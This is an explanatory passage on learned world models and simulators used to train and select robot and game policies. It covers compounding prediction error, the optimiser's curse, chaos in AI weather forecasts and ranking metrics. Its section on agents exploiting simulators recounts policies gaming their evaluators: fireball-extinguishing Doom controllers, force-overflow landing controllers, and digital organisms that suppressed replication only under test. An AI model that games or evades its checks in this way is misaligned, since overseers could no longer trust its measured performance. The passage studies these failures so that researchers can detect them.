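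Short rollouts can't correct an error that is present in the first step. The model that omits the dropped load also omits it in every five-step fragment. If the value function learns only from those fragments, each training target combines five rewards of 1 with the value function's own estimate of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, that estimate settles at 100, just as it does in one long rollout. The drops could lower the estimate only if the team also trained the value function on real outcomes.

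Another option is to predict many steps at once. Luo and colleagues describe models that take a whole sequence of actions and return all the resulting states, without using their own predictions as input. But the outcome of ten steps is harder to learn than the outcome of one, so each prediction may be less accurate.

Developers can also train the model on its own output, so that rollouts resemble its training data. In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train on rollouts of 8 steps, then 16, then 32. They use real frames only to measure the error, never to replace the model's predictions. The training signal passes back through the entire rollout, so early mistakes are also penalised for the later ones they cause. The model also moves stored image content along its predicted path instead of redrawing the scene each time. On 1,024 recorded robot episodes, its mean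 squared pixel error over 32 frames was 0.0051, compared with 0.0086 for the best of four other models. Those models differed in design and training data, so the comparison can't show how much the longer training rollouts contributed.

*Persistent Robot World Models* takes a similar approach but trains the world model with reinforcement learning. Starting from one real observation, the model generates between zero and nine clips, which fills its history with its own errors. It then generates 16 alternative continuations from that same history. A program scores each continuation by how closely it resembles the real camera footage, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Over rollouts of about 11 seconds, the trained model beat the original in about 98% of paired comparisons, and human raters preferred its videos 80% of the time.

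Exposing the model to its own mistakes may matter more for the improvement than the reward does. In a control experiment, the same researchers gave the model its own flawed history but trained it to reproduce the real frames instead of using the reward. This version matched the reward-trained one on one visual measure and came close on the others. Both the original and the improved model still got worse as rollouts lengthened.

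### Errors that matter and errors that don't

All these methods try to make predictions more accurate, but the team wants a model that identifies good policies. A model can be better at the first and worse at the second, a problem known as objective mismatch. The model that omits dropped loads is correct on 99% of carrying steps, so its prediction loss is low, but it overstates the return by a factor of two. A model that gets the wallpaper wrong in every frame has a high loss but may still score every policy correctly.

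Video models can also score well on whole frames by preserving a static background while mishandling the objects that the robot moves, as *Persistent Robot World Models* notes. The paper therefore measures error on the object pixels separately. On the outside cameras, the improved model reduced a standard measure of perceptual error by 16% on those pixels, compared with 14% over the whole frame. On the real robot, a policy trained on 50 rollouts from the improved model completed an average of 67% of a block-picking task, compared with 56% for a policy trained on 50 rollouts from the original. The model with better video also produced the better policy, although each average comes from only about 20 trials.

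Jiang gives an exact formula for which transition errors count. When the simulator's rewards are correct,

J_sim − J_real = γ/(1 − γ) × average of [Ê V̂(s′) − E V̂(s′)]

The average covers the states the policy visits in reality, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. An error has no effect if it occurs in a state the policy never reaches, or if it swaps one next state for another of equal value, such as a mug landing 5 cm to the left when both places are equally easy to reach. The dropped load matters because it swaps a state worth 100 in the model for one worth 0. The misplaced 1% of probability therefore shifts the expected next value by 1 at each carrying step. Carrying steps make up about half of the weighted average, so with γ at 0.99 the gap is 99 × 0.5, or about 50.

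Value equivalence, the standard that models like MuZero's aim for, follows the same logic. In formal terms, a model is value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions v if one step in the model always gives the same total as one step in reality:

r̂ + γÊ v(s′) = r + γE v(s′)

A model can satisfy this condition and still be wrong about much else. But each policy or reward the team adds to the set gives the model another equation to satisfy. A model that is equivalent for 1,000 clumsy grasping policies may not be equivalent for the better policy that selection produces from them.

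Training for value equivalence can also fail. Jiang shows this with two counterexamples to a simplified form of MuZero's loss, which compares predicted rewards with real ones along recorded sequences of actions. In the first, adapted here to a mug, the mug randomly comes to rest with its handle on the left or the right. A robot then gets a reward of 1 if it reaches for the correct side and 0 if it doesn't. The true model has an expected loss of 1/2, because its randomly drawn handle position differs from the recorded one half the time. A false model, in which the mug always rests in a third position where reaching to either side gives a reward of 1/2, has a loss of only 1/4. Training would therefore select the false model, which predicts a return of 1/2 for a policy that looks before reaching, when that policy's real return is 1.

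In Jiang's second counterexample, which has no randomness, the real environment gives no reward for a sequence of H moves to the right. The false model predicts a reward of 100 for that sequence and the correct reward for every other sequence. Random play produces the sequence with probability (1/2)ᴴ, about one in a million for 20 moves, so the recordings would almost never reveal the mistake. A model trained to predict the next state would not have this problem, because the false model constantly gets ordinary states wrong, and those errors are missed only when training ignores everything except reward.

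*Predict the Reward, Not the World* goes further and drops the rollout. For agents that do machine-learning work, it compares simulating each candidate action with predicting the candidate's final value directly. If the direct prediction is never off by more than ε_w, the top-ranked candidate's true value is at most 2ε_w below the best candidate's, however long the task is. But the bound doesn't guarantee that ε_w is small. The predictor has to learn the effect of the whole task at once, which is the same difficulty that multi-step models face.

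### Chaos and the two-week forecast

In some environments even a tiny error grows exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error ε₀, the error grows as e^(λt), and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches a. The useful horizon is then

T = (1/λ) ln(a/ε₀)

Each tenfold improvement in starting accuracy adds the same amount of time, ln(10)/λ. In AI weather models, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measures λ at about 0.3 to 0.5 per day, so errors double roughly every two days. At that rate, observations ten times as accurate would add 5 to 8 days to a forecast, and observations a thousand times as accurate would add only 14 to 23.

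The formula still allows forecasts of any length if the initial error is small enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may not, because errors grow much faster at small scales. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) contrasts an early estimate that errors in large weather systems double in about 5 days with a doubling time of a few minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm. Errors in small structures quickly spread to larger ones. If an error takes 7 days to spread through the largest scale, 3.5 days through the next largest, then 1.75 and so on, the total can never exceed 14 days, no matter how small the structure in which it began. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how better observations could extend forecasts by less and less, up to a finite limit.

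*Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling* (2026) reports another departure from the exponential formula, in turbulent flow. Errors as large as a neural network's skip the exponential phase and grow linearly, at a rate that doesn't depend on their source. When growth is linear, halving an already small error barely extends the forecast.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. That report found that errors doubled every 5 days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Day-to-day forecasts for the middle latitudes are now useful for about 10 days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting the starting error tenfold would extend this to about 15 days.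 The logarithmic formula gives the same gain of about 5 days if errors double every day and a half.

An experiment with GraphCast challenges the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. GraphCast is a Google DeepMind weather model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to make the next one. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, the researchers repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in weather observations, and they reduced the average error at 10 days by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. Fits longer than 14 days needed 64-bit numbers because the adjustments became too fine for 32-bit ones.

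Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method requires data on the weather it is forecasting. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting conditions exist. Even that claim is uncertain, because the adjustments may compensate for GraphCast's faults as well as for errors in the observations. When they gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. A real correction to the observations should help any good model, so the smaller gain suggests that some of GraphCast's improvement came from compensating for its own faults. However, Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the comparison may overstate this effect.

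AI weather models may also be poor tools for measuring how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the models they tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Some showed no such growth, and in others it came from numerical noise.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing growth to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. The researchers tested this on a simplified system by Lorenz with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at coarse time steps, made good forecasts but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on complete data reproduced something close to it, but their forecasts of the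 slow variables were about seven times worse. The coarse networks had learned the average influence of the fast variables without tracking them, so they avoided the errors in those variables.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its developers trained separate versions to predict 24 hours and 1 hour ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version on its own output and found that the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. Tiny errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour version. That version makes 24 times as many predictions over the same period, so ordinary compounding of errors probably explains part of the difference. But compounding can't easily explain the experiments on Lorenz's system, where networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their good forecasts even at the finest time step.

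On this account, GraphCast's errors grow slowly because of what its data omit, so their slow growth is weak evidence that errors grow as slowly in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real weather and not just other runs of GraphCast. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz supposed. Neither study settles the matter, and two weeks remains a reasonable guide to how far ahead forecasters can predict without hindsight.

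Chaos limits selection less than it limits forecasting, because a policy's score is an average over many runs. A simulator that can't predict where a particular mug will roll may still predict that a grip fails 30% of the time, much as climate models estimate average rainfall without predicting the weather on a given day. The omissions that make AI weather models good forecasters could be more dangerous in selection. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified models with missing variables that fail to reproduce how a system responds to an outside push, and a new policy is also an outside push.

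## How selection favours a simulator's mistakes

An error that hardly matters when a simulator scores one policy can decide which of 1,000 policies scores highest. If the grasping team picks a policy in advance and the simulator's errors average zero, the simulator is about as likely to underrate that policy as to overrate it. But if the team runs all 1,000 and keeps the top scorer, it selects both for real quality and for errors that raise a policy's score.

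### The optimiser's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits them with showing that estimates for selected options are too high on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. For n policies with simulated scores J₁ to Jₙ, it gives

E[max(J₁, …, Jₙ)] ≥ max(E[J₁], …, E[Jₙ])

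When a simulator scores several policies, the highest score is, on average, at least as high as the average score of any one policy. Suppose two policies each succeed 50% of the time, and the simulator independently scores each one 5 points too high or 5 points too low with equal probability. The higher score is 55% three times out of four and 45% otherwise, so it averages 52.5%, even though the simulator is right on average about each policy.

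With many candidates, the effect has a simple formula if true values and simulator errors are independent and both follow normal distributions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true values, r the correlation between simulated and true scores, and mₙ the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Measured from the average policy,

winner's simulated score = mₙσ/r

winner's true value = r · mₙσ

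The simulated scores include errors, so they vary more than the true values. Their standard deviation is σ/r, which puts the winner's score mₙσ/r above the average. On average, only a fraction r² of any policy's lead in the simulator is real, so the winner's expected true lead is r² · mₙσ/r = r · mₙσ. Selection by true scores would gain mₙσ, so selection in the simulator keeps a fraction r of that gain.

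For 1,000 candidates, mₙ is 3.24. With r at 0.87, the simulator's winner is 2.8 standard deviations better than the average policy, compared with 3.2 for the winner of real selection. If the 1,000 policies have an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner of real selection succeeds 82% of the time. The simulator's winner succeeds 78% of the time, four points less, but the simulator scores it at 87%, which is nine points too high.

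*Valuing Winners* treats these as separate problems that need different corrections. The team could remove the nine points of optimism by shrinking every score towards the average by the factor r². That wouldn't change the order of the policies, so it couldn't recover the other four points.

On these assumptions, the simulator saves a lot of real testing. Real trials also have errors, because of luck, and the same formula approximately covers them. With 20 real trials per policy, r is about 0.67 and the winner's true success rate is about 72%. Matching the simulator would take about 75 real trials of every policy, or 64 days in the automated cell described earlier. Testing more candidates in the simulator can also make up for its errors. At r = 0.87, the winner among about 6,000 simulated candidates is as good as the winner among 1,000 candidates whose true scores are known exactly, but at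 r = 0.5 it would take more than 10 billion simulated candidates to find one as good.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured how much selection inflates a score while choosing between versions of a policy for a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The version that looked best over 60 games won 45% of them but only 34% of 300 fresh games. A later version won 74% of its 300 selection games and 70% of 600 fresh ones. All these games were played in the real environment, so the inflated selection scores came from luck, not from simulator errors.

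### One bug among a thousand candidates

The formula fails if a simulator's errors depend on how good a policy is. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two video models on eight robot policies. It takes the scores from LIBERO, a hand-written simulator, as the true ones. One model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points and ranked several policies in the wrong order. The other model's scores were within 7 points of the true ones for all eight policies. Errors like the first model's could lead the team to reject its best policy.

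Rare, very large errors can do more damage. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug in the simulator, such as fingers that pass into the mug and lock there, and so outscores every policy that does not. The probability that at least one of n candidates exploits the bug is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table uses the earlier success rates and r = 0.87, and assumes that a policy that exploits the bug succeeds 10% of the time on the robot.

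| Candidates | Probability that a bug wins | Winner's real success rate without bugs | Winner's average real success rate with bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 72% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 78% | 35% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 84% | 10% |

When the simulator has bugs, the team gets the best result by testing about 50 candidates, and simulating any more than that makes the result worse. Testing more candidates would always help if the simulator had no bugs.

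If one of the 1,000 policies scores 100% in simulation but 10% on the robot, the correlation between the two scores falls only from 0.87 to about 0.84, so it gives little warning. Testing 20 randomly chosen policies on the robot has a 2% chance of including the faulty one. Testing the selected policy would reveal the problem within a few trials, so validation needs to include the policies that selection favours.

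Assuming a fixed rate of one in 1,000 is also optimistic, because training does not sample policies at random. Each update moves the policy in a direction that raises its simulated return, so a slight exploit that earns a little extra reward can grow into a full one. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of closed-loop exploitation the most stringent test of a simulator's reliability.

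*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it form such a pair. To rule out these pairs, both returns must rise in the same directions everywhere, and the paper proves that the simulated and real rankings of all policies are then identical. The result holds for environments with finitely many states and actions, whenever the candidates include all small variations of some policy. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

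The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. If a simulator's ranking differs from the real one, it must reverse some pair of policies, tie two that really differ, or separate two that are really tied. The theorem rules out simulators that make only the last two kinds of error. It doesn't show that the reversals are large or that the winner is bad. It also doesn't cover a fixed list of 1,000 policies, although the paper finds no general guarantee of safety for such lists either.

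The paper therefore also considers a tolerance ε, and asks when no pair can exist in which reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and e_p is the model's largest transition error, this holds as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/e_p)]

The formula follows from the tighter version of the simulation lemma. With a tolerance of 1, which equals the largest reward available in one step, a transition error of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.1%, extends the horizon only to about 33 steps.

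### Agents that exploited their simulators

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Doom agent is probably the best-known case. Their model produced a probability distribution for the next frame and for whether the player died, and a setting called the temperature controlled how random the samples from it were. At low temperatures, the evolved controllers found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how the agent also learned to extinguish approaching fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. Controllers trained at a temperature of 0.1 survived for about 2,100 steps in the model but 190 in the game, slightly fewer than a player pressing buttons at random.

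At higher temperatures the fireballs became less predictable, and a trick that depended on one exact sequence of errors no longer worked reliably. Controllers trained at 1.15 averaged about 920 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the game, so scores in the harder model now underestimated real performance. At 1.3 the real score dropped to about 750, because too much randomness made the task harder to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the actual game to find the best temperature.

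Hand-written simulators have bugs too. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected accounts of such bugs from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft, and scored them partly on how little force they put on the plane. Some controllers applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, so they received perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed the aircraft.

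In another case from the collection, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. His program tested every mutant in isolation and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The population evolved to hold back replication in response to inputs that occurred only in the test, and to replicate quickly everywhere else.

Model exploitation is easy to confuse with a badly chosen reward. When Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed in the 1990s, some evolved into tall towers that briefly reached a high speed by falling over. The simulated gravity was correct, and a real tower would have earned the same score. Better physics would not have fixed the problem, and real trials would have helped only if someone had watched them and changed the reward.

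Kieto's battle game shows how hard it can be to detect exploitation from inside a model. The policy trained only on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, while separate games in the actual environment measured its progress. In two early runs, it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. During the slower run's decline, the simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other simulated measure did much better. In the actual game, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model gave too much reward for safe activities, and the training reward penalised deaths, so avoiding fights scored well in simulation.

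Before those runs, the model had correctly predicted how often towers fell in its own training games. In games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as actually occurred. Selection had moved the policy into situations where the model's errors made the policy look better than it was.

Robot video models make a similar mistake, which *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) calls hallucinated success. The model shows the robot's hand grasping and lifting an object when the real hand misses it. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) traces the problem to training on human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, so the model has seen few missed grasps. In the paper's comparison, hallucinated success was the most common fault of models trained on such data. A model trained on a robot's own unsupervised play, including its slips and collisions, predicted failures better.

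Exploiting a model's errors does not always ruin a policy. In several of Yin and colleagues' runs, the policy learned actions that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the model, and it often still worked well on the robot. They suggest that the policy had also learned something useful, and that the situations that would have triggered the nonsensical actions never arose in practice. But they also saw policies succeed less often on the robot after prolonged training, while their simulated scores kept improving. Both observations come from a small set of tasks, with 20 robot trials per version of each policy, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

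### What a simulator leaves out

Selection in a simulator can also miss a good candidate that relies on something the simulator omits. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip, in an area of 100 logic cells that a program could rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock to measure time. For several thousand generations, his system loaded each design onto the chip, played the tones, scored the output voltage and bred new designs from the best.

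The resulting circuit used fewer than 40 cells. Five of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A standard digital simulator represents each cell as a switch and leaves out such effects, so it would have given this design a poor score, and a team selecting in that simulator would not have learned that the design was possible.

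The circuit also came to depend on its surroundings. It worked less well in another part of the chip and became unreliable outside a temperature range of about ten degrees. Real-world selection can reward only effects that exist, but some of those may exist only in the laboratory. In 2002, for example, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved circuits that were supposed to oscillate. Some of the circuits picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which gave them a good score only in that room.

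Kieto's policy made little use of a skill that was mostly missing from the learned model it trained in. The model reproduced towers and troop movements well, but only 17% of the stuns (attacks that briefly freeze an opponent) that occurred in real games. The policy used a stun before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the game's built-in opponent, and won mainly by destroying towers. Kieto infers that policies acquire the strengths and gaps of the model they train in. One policy in one game is limited evidence for that, but it is what we would expect from selection, since stuns were too rare in the model to earn much reward.

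### What the remedies cost

One way to find out where a world model is unreliable is to train several on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. These ensembles tend to agree where the recordings are plentiful and disagree where they are sparse, so their disagreement u(s, a) is a rough measure of error. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward at every step:

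penalised reward = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a cut-off instead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes how MOReL sends a rollout into an absorbing state, which the rollout can never leave, whenever uncertainty about a transition is high. That state has a low reward, so the policy learns to avoid whatever leads to it.

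If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the harm the model's error could do there, a policy's penalised return can't exceed its real return. The selected policy may do better on the robot than its score, but on average it can't do worse. This prevents the overestimate that the optimiser's curse would otherwise produce, provided that u reliably measures error.

The penalty also lowers the scores of good but unfamiliar policies. Suppose a familiar grip scores 75% in simulation with an uncertainty of 3 points, and a new grip scores 90% with an uncertainty of 20. The familiar grip wins by 72 to 70 when λ is 1, but the new grip wins by 80 to 73.5 when λ is 0.5. If the new grip exploits a bug, the stronger penalty prevents a failure, but if it really succeeds 85% of the time, the team ends up with a grip that succeeds about ten points less often. The team can't tell which case applies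 from the simulator alone. Yang lists the need for such pessimism as a limitation of learning from fixed data, along with unstable training and sensitivity to settings like λ.

The models in an ensemble also share blind spots. If the recordings contain no dropped loads, five models trained on them will probably all predict that loads never drop, and the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero where the simulator is wrong.

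*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure for video models. It trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable a generated clip is, by comparing generated clips with real recordings of the same actions. During policy training, it multiplies the reward by (1 − αH), where H is the estimated unreliability and α sets the strength of the penalty. In LIBERO, this raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the best competing method. Weak penalties let through too many misleading rewards, while strong ones discarded useful experience. The best α was 0.3 on two of the three groups of tasks and 1 on the third, where errors built up more.

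Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group using results from LIBERO, which stands in for the real world in these tests. A team with only a world model would not have these results. Chen and colleagues also ran a test on a physical robot, covering two tasks with 20 trials per method on each. The new policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the original in 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

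Making a model less optimistic does not necessarily improve selection. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding a policy's failures to a robot world model's training data cut the model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it lowered the values of successful and failing actions alike. If every score falls by the same amount, the same policy is still selected. The paper's own repair method distinguished successes from failures better than a cruder alternative, but using the repaired model to pick the best of several candidates had no statistically established benefit.

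A team can instead keep the policy near behaviour in the model's training data. Dreamer 4 does this by penalising departures from human play. Kieto adds a penalty of 0.3 times the KL divergence between the current policy and an anchor, the version with the best record in real games so far. In a separate test from the same starting policy, this anchor prevented the collapse, while removing the penalty for deaths only delayed it by about ten updates. But a fixed anchor also rules out better policies that are very different from it, so Kieto moves the anchor when a new version wins at least nine more games out of 300 on fresh starting conditions.

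A team can also update the model as the policy changes, by collecting new runs. Jiang and colleagues first fitted a video model to 1,500 recorded runs, trained a policy inside it, and then refitted the model with 1,000 runs by the improved policy. They also started some rollouts near the moments where the policy had failed, so that the model had fewer steps in which to make errors. Average success in LIBERO rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method with the same 2,500 runs. The two methods also used different video models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refitting. Chen and colleagues later ran Jiang's method without refitting and reached 60.9% on three groups of tasks, where the original had averaged 80.8%. That suggests refitting matters a good deal, although the two training set-ups also differed in other ways.

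*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes searching for errors more aggressively. It treats training as a game in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference. This focuses training on the errors that selection would favour. But the method needs information about real returns, which existing recordings may not contain for unusual policies.

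Yin and colleagues recommend using results on the robot to decide when to stop training, or keeping the policy close to its pretrained version. Kieto combined a moving anchor with a model that was continually refitted to the policy's latest games. The policy's win rate in real games rose from 34% to 70% on one side of the map. Kieto attributes about nine points of that rise to the refitted model. The policy never won from the other side, and neither did the game's built-in opponent when it played against itself. The policy never trained directly on real games, but the whole process used about 46,000 of them, mostly to choose between versions of the policy.

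## How well rankings made in world models match real trials

A world model that correctly ranked fully trained policies would have made most of Kieto's 46,000 real games unnecessary. In 2026, several groups tested whether world models can do this, using an experiment called policy evaluation. They ran each policy many times on a robot and counted the successes. They then gave a world model a real starting image and let the same policies act inside it. A person or another AI model watched the resulting videos and marked each run as a success or a failure. This gave each policy a real success rate and a simulated one.

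Ranking finished policies is an easier test for a simulator than training them, because a finished policy can't adapt to the simulator's errors. But the optimiser's curse still applies when a team picks the top scorer.

### Two measures of agreement

Most studies report the Pearson correlation. If Sᵢ is the simulated success rate of policy i, Rᵢ is its real one, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all policies, then

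r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

A Pearson correlation (r) of 1 means that the pairs of simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Adding ten points to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves r unchanged.

The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts only errors of order. Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with SIMPLER, a set of hand-written simulations of robot tasks. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, and otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes the worst violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

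MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time on the robot, and 60%, 65% and 20% of the time in the world model. The correlation between the two sets of success rates is 0.96, but a team that picked the policy with the highest score in the world model would get the second-best one, which succeeds ten percentage points less often on the robot than the best. The first two policies each have a rank violation of ten points and the third has none, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 6.7 points.

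MMRV is closer to what the team cares about, but because it is an average, it can hide a bad mistake at the top of the ranking. If the model's winner is not the best policy, the winner and the best policy each have a violation at least as large as the team's loss. With N policies, the loss can therefore be as high as N × MMRV / 2. For 18 policies and an MMRV of 3.5 points, the loss could be about 31 points.

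### Eighteen policies on a real robot

Yin and colleagues compared 18 policies, a large number for a study with real robots. They trained the policies on human demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so that some policies were good and others poor. Each policy had 20 trials on the robot and 50 in a world model trained on 30 hours of the robot's own play with bowls, blocks, a towel and other objects. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.88.

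With 18 policies, that correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.95. At the lower end, the simulated scores would account for less than half of the variation in the real ones.

Chance variation in the trials makes the world model look less accurate than it is. When the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points for 20 trials and 7 for 50 simulated runs. If the true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, even a perfect world model would typically show a correlation of only about 0.94 in this experiment, and a measured correlation of 0.88 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.93.

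The wide spread of policies makes the model look more accurate. On the same assumptions, its errors have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is small next to a spread of 30 points but larger than the 10-point spread assumed earlier for the 1,000 grasping policies. With errors of that size, the correlation among those policies would be about 0.65, and the simulator's winner would succeed about 71% of the time, compared with 78% at a correlation of 0.87. A team therefore can't apply a published correlation to a set of policies that are much more alike.

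A real ranking based on 20 trials per policy is also unreliable. If one policy truly succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, 20 trials of each will put them in the wrong order about one time in five, and a perfect simulator would then appear wrong. Telling a 90% policy from an 88% one takes about 1,900 trials of each. The experiment can show that a world model separates good policies from poor ones, but it is far too small to test the choice among the best few.

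A world model could also produce the right success rate if it added some false failures and missed a similar number of real ones. Yin and colleagues checked for this by having people sort the failures by type. For several policies, the mix of types in the world model broadly matched the mix on the robot. World models trained on human-collected data captured only a narrow set of failures, and their scores were often far from the real ones.

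### Replaying recorded actions

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, compared two policies on five tasks, including putting a marker in a cup, putting a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans into a bowl. The policies were the widely used π0.5 and a fine-tuned version of it, with 20 real trials per task. Their world model, WEAVER, learned first from a large public collection of robot recordings and then from 250 runs of π0.5 on these five tasks.

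| World model | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Typical error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World (an earlier model) | 0.55 | 21.5 points | 41 points |
| WEAVER before fine-tuning | 0.56 | 15.5 points | 36 points |
| WEAVER after fine-tuning | 0.86 | 3.5 points | 19 points |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.87 matches the Spearman correlation (which compares ranks instead of values) in its detailed results. The typical error, measured as a root mean square, is 19 points, which is still large enough to matter for selection.

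Jain and colleagues recorded the robot's actions during the real trials, replayed them in WEAVER, and had people judge whether each generated video ended in success. The policies never acted inside the model. The test shows how well WEAVER predicts the results of given actions, but the team can score a policy this way only after running it on the robot. Replay also makes agreement easier because each simulated run copies the starting position and actions of a particular real run, so an unlucky start lowers both scores.

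Two policies and five tasks give only ten pairs of success rates. If all ten are used and treated as independent, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.97.

When tasks are pooled, a world model can also get a high correlation just by predicting which tasks are hard. Suppose the average success rates on five tasks are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and policy A is ten points better than policy B on every task. A world model that predicts the task averages correctly, but predicts that B is ten points better on every task, would still have a correlation of 0.94 while ranking the two policies wrongly on all five. Nothing suggests that WEAVER does this, but a pooled correlation can't rule it out. A team selecting a policy for one task needs the correlation within that task, and estimating it takes many more than two policies.

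Fine-tuning also took 250 runs, more than the 200 trials needed to test two policies on five tasks with 20 trials per task. It would save effort only if the team went on to evaluate many more policies on the same tasks.

### Cheaper simulated runs

A world model that generates video by removing noise can save computing time by making fewer passes over each frame. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested how this affects policy evaluation. They compared five world models that differ in how they compress images into latent states. Ordinary training requires only that the image can be reconstructed from the latent state. They added a second objective to two of the models. In one, the next latent state had to be easy to predict from the current state and action (latent prediction). In the other, the action had to be recoverable from the latent states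 before and after it (inverse dynamics). They also built a decoder that takes an earlier frame as input, so the latent state doesn't have to store what hasn't changed.

Three robot policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, acted inside each world model on 17 tasks, and the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 judged the videos. The table gives the correlation between these judgments and real success rates across policies and tasks. It also gives a standard measure of perceptual error on short clips, where lower is better.

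| Training of the latent states | Perceptual error, 2 passes | Correlation, 10 passes | Correlation, 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no further training | 0.250 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.232 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, new decoder | 0.198 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Reconstruction and inverse dynamics, new decoder | 0.162 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Reconstruction and latent prediction, new decoder | 0.177 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

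At ten passes, the differences between the models are too small to interpret. Each correlation has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.10, and the model with inverse dynamics did no better than the one with no further training. At two passes, the three models without a second objective were nearly useless for evaluation, while the one with latent prediction did as well as it did at ten passes. That difference is much larger than the standard errors, although each model was trained only once.

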